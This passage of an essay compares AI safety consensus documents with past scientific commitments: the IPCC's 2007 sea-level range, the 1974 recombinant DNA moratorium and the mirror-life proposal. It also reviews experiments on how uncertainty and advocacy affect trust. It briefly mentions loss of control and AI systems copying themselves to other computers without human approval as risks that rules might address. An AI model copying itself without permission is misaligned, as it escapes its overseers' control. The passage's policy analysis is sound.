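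In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found much the same in a study of COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people. Giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number and had no effect on trust in the source.

These results count against the fear that scientists will look incompetent if they admit how uncertain a number is. They also suggest that words such as "could" aren't a safe substitute for a range, and readers often misunderstand them. But the experiments were about present-day facts, such as the number of tigers, which someone could in principle measure better, whereas nobody can count future catastrophes.

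The ranges were also much narrower than those for AI risk. The widest, for a fall in unemployment, ran from 17,000 to 215,000, a factor of about 13. In the earlier example of a divided committee, the five estimates ran from 0.1% to 50%, a factor of 500. Van der Bles and colleagues found in one experiment that doubling the width of the range made little difference, but they didn't test a range as wide as the committee's.

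The source of the uncertainty may matter more than its size. A range around an unemployment figure reflects the limits of a survey, whereas a range of opinions about extinction shows that experts disagree. In a 2020 review of experiments on uncertainty in science communication, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that error ranges and probabilities tended to have neutral or positive effects, but that disagreement among scientists tended to have negative ones. Publishing every contributor's estimate might therefore lose some trust. But the 2025 Singapore contributors had already told readers that experts disagreed about loss of control, so they may have lost much of that trust without giving readers the numbers.

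### Warnings about AI

Experiments on AI warnings have mostly measured whether people become more worried, not whether they trust the scientists who warn them. In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three experiments with 10,800 participants. Those who read about catastrophic risks became more concerned about them and remained just as concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against one reason for staying quiet about extinction, the worry that mentioning it distracts people from present harms.

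The organisers of the Harvard event in March 2026 surveyed people before and after a discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title is an unhedged warning. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the 89 participants' median estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates and nobody raised them.

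A blunt warning can apparently sway newcomers, at least for an evening. But the audience chose to attend, there was no comparison group, and the survey didn't measure whether people's trust in the speakers changed. It also couldn't test the most serious danger to credibility, a definite warning that turns out to be wrong. A scientist who says disaster will probably come by 2030 may persuade people now but lose their trust if it doesn't.

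Saying too little can also damage trust. *What is the role of scientists in meeting the environmental challenges* notes the danger of crying wolf but argues that scientists might lose as much credibility by failing to advocate action on a threat they judge extreme. None of the trust experiments here measured this loss of credibility. To do so, researchers would have to tell participants that a disaster had happened and that the scientists had privately expected it.

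### From one scientist to a hundred

The table applies these results to the commitments that the AI documents avoid, and to a few others for comparison. The downsides listed are rough judgements, because none is based on an experiment with an actual consensus document about AI.

| Commitment | Closest evidence | Likely cost to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range for a probability or date | van der Bles and colleagues, Kerr and colleagues | Very small for the source, though reported disagreement may add to it |
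| More safety research or incident reporting | Kotcher's posts on general action and power plants | Little or none |
| A pause, or a rule on open weights | Kotcher's nuclear post, Beall and colleagues | Some, mainly among people who oppose the measure |
| Naming a company for a documented failing | None of these experiments | Unknown |
| Backing a party or candidate | Zhang | Large among the other side's supporters |

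Joint documents differ from a Facebook post by Dr Wilson in ways that could make any loss of trust larger or smaller. Eos noted that people might react differently to advocacy by an institution or professional society. A well-known institution can also affect the reputation of other scientists. Zhang suspected that trust in US scientists was affected partly because people see *Nature* as representative of science. If the International Report made an unpopular recommendation, AI researchers who had nothing to do with it might lose some trust too.

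However, agreement itself seems to increase trust. *Learning from and about scientists* describes an experiment with 2,545 Americans in which learning that climate scientists agree also made the scientists seem more credible. This increase in credibility, especially in perceived skill, accounted for up to about 40% of the message's effect on belief in human-caused climate change. A hundred scientists who make a recommendation together may therefore lose less credibility than one who makes it alone, provided they actually agree.

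Another difference is that nearly all of these studies tested members of the public, whereas Bengio and colleagues write mainly for policymakers. An official may care less about whether a scientist seems likeable and more about whether the advice is usable or will embarrass her minister. Governments also nominate the advisory panel and can stop doing so. A survey experiment can't show whether they would withdraw over a recommendation, so the history of scientific bodies that have made recommendations is better evidence.

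## What other scientific bodies left out or committed to

Scientists in other fields have also had to choose between cautious and definite wording. In 2007, climate scientists published a sea-level range that left out a poorly understood danger. Molecular biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments in 1974, and another group advised against ever creating one new kind of organism in 2024.

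### A range with a missing part

In 2001 the IPCC, the United Nations climate panel, thought it very unlikely that rapid changes in the ice sheets would speed up sea-level rise this century. By its next assessment, parts of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets were thinning quickly. The IPCC (2007) acknowledged that the best models could not rule out larger changes, because they lacked some of the processes that thin an ice sheet at its edges. Michael Oppenheimer, a Princeton geoscientist and IPCC author, told Scienceline (2007) that Greenland's ice could raise sea level by over twenty feet and West Antarctica's by about fifteen.

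The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2007) projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres between the end of the 20th century and the 2090s. It stated that this range excluded future rapid changes in ice flow. It also warned that larger rises were possible and that scientists understood the ice too poorly to give an upper bound.

The range did include some ice flow. In the full report, the IPCC estimated how much the recent acceleration was adding to sea level each year and assumed that this would continue unchanged. If the acceleration was instead a short-term adjustment that would fade, the sea would rise about 2 centimetres less. If it grew with global temperature, the top of the range would go up by 10 to 20 centimetres, to as much as 79 centimetres. The assumption could therefore underestimate the rise by up to ten times as much as it could overestimate it. The IPCC mentioned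 the larger figure in the summary's text but left it out of the range.

Jonathan Gregory, one of the authors, told Scienceline that faster ice flow was left out because some scientists suspected the changes were "transient effects" and not necessarily due to global warming, and because ice sheets take centuries to melt.

Many readers took 59 centimetres as the worst case. The top of the 2001 range had been 88 centimetres, so scientists also seemed to have become less worried. A *Wall Street Journal* editorial in February 2007 said the high-end estimate had halved, from three feet to 17 inches. But three feet was the top of the old range, and 17 inches is about the middle of the 2007 range for the highest-emissions scenario. The editorial also treated the new figure as if it covered everything the ice might do.

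That September, *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argued that governments now needed a full exploration of uncertainty more than they needed consensus. It said that the search for consensus had drawn attention to expected outcomes, and that the published numbers had then become fixed in policymakers' minds while more extreme possibilities were overlooked. In a 2008 letter to *Science*, *A closer look at the IPCC report*, IPCC scientists replied that it was misleading to suggest that a premature drive for consensus had led them to understate the risk. Their defence was fair, since the warning was in print and the published research gave them no good basis for an upper bound, but people who copy numbers from a table can easily leave out the warning beside it.

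The climate scientist James Hansen had already described a wider habit of "scientific reticence" about ice sheets. Hansen (2007) accepted that caution has merits but feared that too much of it could "lock in future disasters". Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) developed this idea in *Climate change prediction*. They found that climate scientists tended towards "erring on the side of least drama", the opposite of the alarmism that sceptics often accuse them of. They traced this bias partly to professional norms such as restraint, dispassion and moderation, which may lead a scientist to demand more evidence for an alarming result than for a dull one.

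Not every climate scientist accepts the thesis that scientists avoid drama. A contributor to RealClimate (2019) thought the examples, including the ice sheets, showed a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning. This explanation fits the 2007 range well, because the range included what the models could calculate and the rest was described in words. In the case of AI, scientists who avoid drama would play down extreme risks in general, while scientists who trust only what they can measure would be firm about test scores and vague about loss of control. The International AI Safety Report is closer to the second pattern.

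The IPCC later addressed the missing part separately. In 2013 it included some rapid ice flow and projected a likely rise of 52 to 98 centimetres by 2100 in the highest-emissions scenario. It added that a collapse of Antarctic ice resting on the seabed could contribute several tenths of a metre more. Abraham (2013), in *Experts say the IPCC underestimated future sea level rise*, took the change, along with a new survey of experts, as a sign that earlier projections had been too conservative. In 2021 the IPCC gave a likely range of 63 to 101 centimetres for a similar scenario and stated, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out.

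Nobody will know until the 2090s whether the IPCC's 2007 range for sea-level rise was too low, but a port authority can use the 2021 format. It can build an ordinary sea wall for one metre of rise and check whether a nuclear plant would survive two, although the scientists never agreed on a probability for two. AI scientists have described their extreme case at length without giving either kind of figure. This avoids the IPCC's mistake of publishing a precise range that readers took to be complete, but it leaves readers without any range.

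### A moratorium on two kinds of experiment

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from different organisms and join the pieces into recombinant DNA. They put genes from a toad and a fruit fly into bacteria, mostly *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Some of them worried that a laboratory strain carrying a gene from a tumour virus might infect people. The US National Academy of Sciences asked Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, to lead a study group.

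On 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily put off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in a cell. For a third type, putting animal DNA into bacteria, they asked only that researchers weigh the risks carefully first. The moratorium would last until scientists had tried to evaluate the hazards and found "some resolution of the outstanding questions".

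The 11 signatories had very little evidence of danger. They admitted that they were judging potential rather than demonstrated risk, and that the moratorium would delay worthwhile experiments or perhaps lead scientists to abandon them. They gave no probability of an outbreak. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

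The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975, around 150 scientists, along with lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with graded containment. They sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each level to physical precautions, from ordinary laboratory practice up to airlocks and filtered air. For riskier work, they also wanted weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. They still advised against a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned the scheme into guidelines for the researchers it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared outbreaks did not occur. James Watson, who had signed the call for the moratorium, came to regret the whole exercise.

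The request could be this specific partly because the signatories did this kind of work themselves and could describe the dangerous experiments in terms any colleague would recognise. Two of them, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had developed one of the main techniques. *E. coli* was also unusually familiar, and Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* suggests that it may have been the best-understood species in the world, including humans. The list depended on which DNA went into which cell, so a researcher could tell before starting an experiment whether it was on the list.

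The request was also easy to accept. It did not affect most of molecular biology, and the signatories had proposed a meeting to reconsider it. Someone who doubted the danger had to pause certain experiments for only a few months. A laboratory that ignored the request would have risked its reputation and perhaps its public grants.

The Asilomar organisers made agreement easier by keeping biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. The organisers in Singapore similarly excluded AI policy. But the Asilomar agenda still included the decision about which experiments could go ahead, so participants had to reach a position on it. A narrow scope can therefore help a group make a commitment, as long as it includes the central decision.

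### An organism not to create

The proposal on mirror life would put creating a mirror bacterium off limits before anyone was able to do it. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed building blocks and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse all of these molecules. It could feed on nutrients that have no handedness, and many immune defences and the viruses that prey on bacteria might fail to recognise it.

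Creating mirror bacteria used to appeal to some synthetic biologists. In February 2019, about 30 biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to propose bold research for the National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria emerged as a leading candidate, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. The foundation awarded two grants that year totaling nearly $4 million, the Congressional Research Service (2025) reports. Open Philanthropy also began funding work on the dangers.

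*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) appeared in *Science* seven months after the AI paper, accompanied by a technical analysis of about 300 pages. Adamala and colleagues wrote that they "cannot rule out" a mirror bacterium spreading through many ecosystems and causing widespread deadly infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not pose extraordinary dangers. AI developers have used nearly the same words about biological misuse, but responded by adding safeguards and releasing their models.

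The recommendation is unusually detailed:

- Research that aims to create mirror bacteria should not be permitted, and funders should say that they will not support it.
- Nobody should produce a full mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins large enough to build a cell.
- Governments should consider monitoring purchases of the chemical parts of mirror DNA.
- Work on individual mirror molecules, which could make longer-lasting medicines, should continue without new restrictions, as should most research on synthetic cells.

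Adamala and colleagues make no exemption for mirror bacteria with engineered safeguards. They argue that once someone has made a mirror bacterium that depends on a laboratory nutrient, removing the dependence would be fairly easy. They don't specify who should judge whether new evidence is compelling, and neither does the AI halt clause. The omission does less harm in the mirror bacteria case, because the restriction stays in place while the question is disputed, whereas AI development would continue under the halt clause.

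The mirror life paper made a more definite recommendation than the AI paper and had 38 authors, 13 more. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that the group included two Nobel laureates and people who had spent years working towards mirror life, and that its members worked in seven countries, including China and the United States. Most had started out sceptical of the danger. That makes their agreement more impressive than agreement among lifelong campaigners, but people who stayed sceptical presumably didn't sign.

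Some scientists are sceptical. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas told Scientific American that mirror bacteria would compete poorly with natural ones, and doubted the value of raising an alarm so early. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, points to animal studies in which short mirror proteins provoked strong immune responses. He also expects several existing antibiotics to work, according to BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026). *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that early computer simulations gave evidence against the antibiotics claim, while the evidence on immune evasion remained less certain. A British policy centre now funds experiments that address both questions without making a mirror organism.

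Two contributors to Think Global Health knew of nobody still trying to create mirror life. The paper may not be the only reason, since some researchers had changed their minds while preparing it. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that mirror life should not be created unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Several American funders have ruled out paying for it, and a UNESCO bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium. But Ireland found in February 2026 that the major scientific bodies had not put one in place.

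The United Nations' scientific advisers concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life is growing, because laboratories have already built enzymes that copy mirror genetic material. Scientists disagree about whether to build a mirror ribosome, which would assemble mirror proteins. It could make medicines easier to manufacture, but it would also bring scientists closer to building a mirror cell. As of November 2026, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) still estimated that a mirror organism was ten to thirty years away.

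### How far the comparison with AI holds

| | Sea level, 2007 | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Mirror life, 2024 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who profits | Much of the world economy | Hardly anyone yet | Nobody yet | Developers, investors and customers |
| How far it has advanced | Over a century of emissions | First experiments done | Ten to thirty years away | On sale, though current systems can't cause full loss of control |
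| How many could do it | Billions of people emit | Specialist laboratories | Nobody yet | A few companies at the frontier, many users of open models |
| Whether the danger can be specified | In centimetres | By type of DNA and host | Clearly for the organism, less so for its parts | For some behaviours, but rarely as a level |

Money is the most obvious difference, but it doesn't explain everything. A biologist who gave up mirror cells lost a research goal, whereas a company that stops training frontier models could lose its main source of income to a rival. Yet Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and the patents eventually earned about $255 million. Mirror life might attract investors too. John Glass, one of the 38 authors, told Noema he could imagine a drug company promising to keep it safely contained. Profit may explain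 why a mixed group can't agree on a pause, but most of the AI documents also set no limit on AI systems copying themselves to other computers without permission, which nobody makes money from.

Adamala and colleagues also had the advantage of being early. Sana Zakaria of the research institute RAND Europe told Ireland that policy on AI, by contrast, is "playing catch-up". But the systems that worry AI scientists most do not exist yet, so AI scientists could in principle treat them as biologists treat mirror bacteria. This is harder with AI because each model on the way to a dangerous one can be a valuable product, whereas a partly built mirror bacterium is of little use to anyone.

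The route also affects which kind of rule makes sense. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that mirror life would give few reliable warning signs and that the first success might already be too late to contain. They therefore think rules that adapt as evidence arrives would offer little protection. Such rules are more reasonable for AI because testers can watch some abilities grow from one model to the next, though they are less reasonable when an ability jumps suddenly.

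Few organisations can afford to train a frontier AI model, so regulators would have fewer developers to watch than Berg had laboratories to persuade. That advantage is lost once a developer publishes a model's weights. Berg also did not have to win over competing governments. Kalra and colleagues think that lasting prevention of mirror life depends on engaging China early and openly, and that working only with allies could provoke the competition it was meant to avoid. That advice applies at least as well to AI, where the competition has already begun.

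Specifying the danger is harder for AI than for either of the biological cases. Sebastian Oehm, another of the 38 authors, told BBC Science Focus that mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are the reverse, so scientists can defend one and oppose the other. In contrast, an AI model that is good at finding software flaws helps both people who repair them and people who exploit them. There are exceptions, though. The mirror ribosome is harder to classify than mirror molecules or bacteria, and the Beijing scientists' rule against AI systems copying themselves without human approval is about as definite as anything in Berg's letter.

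A halt on AI development is also harder to time. A biologist who read the letter in 1974 could decide whether to cancel an experiment before starting it, because she knew what she was about to combine. An AI developer usually learns what a model can do only after training it, so a halt "in response to worrying capabilities" may begin after the dangerous model already exists. A cap on computing power, like the one Miotti proposed, comes closest to Berg's list, since developers can estimate in advance how many operations a training run will need. But computing power is a less precise guide to danger than the name of a tumour virus, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of it.
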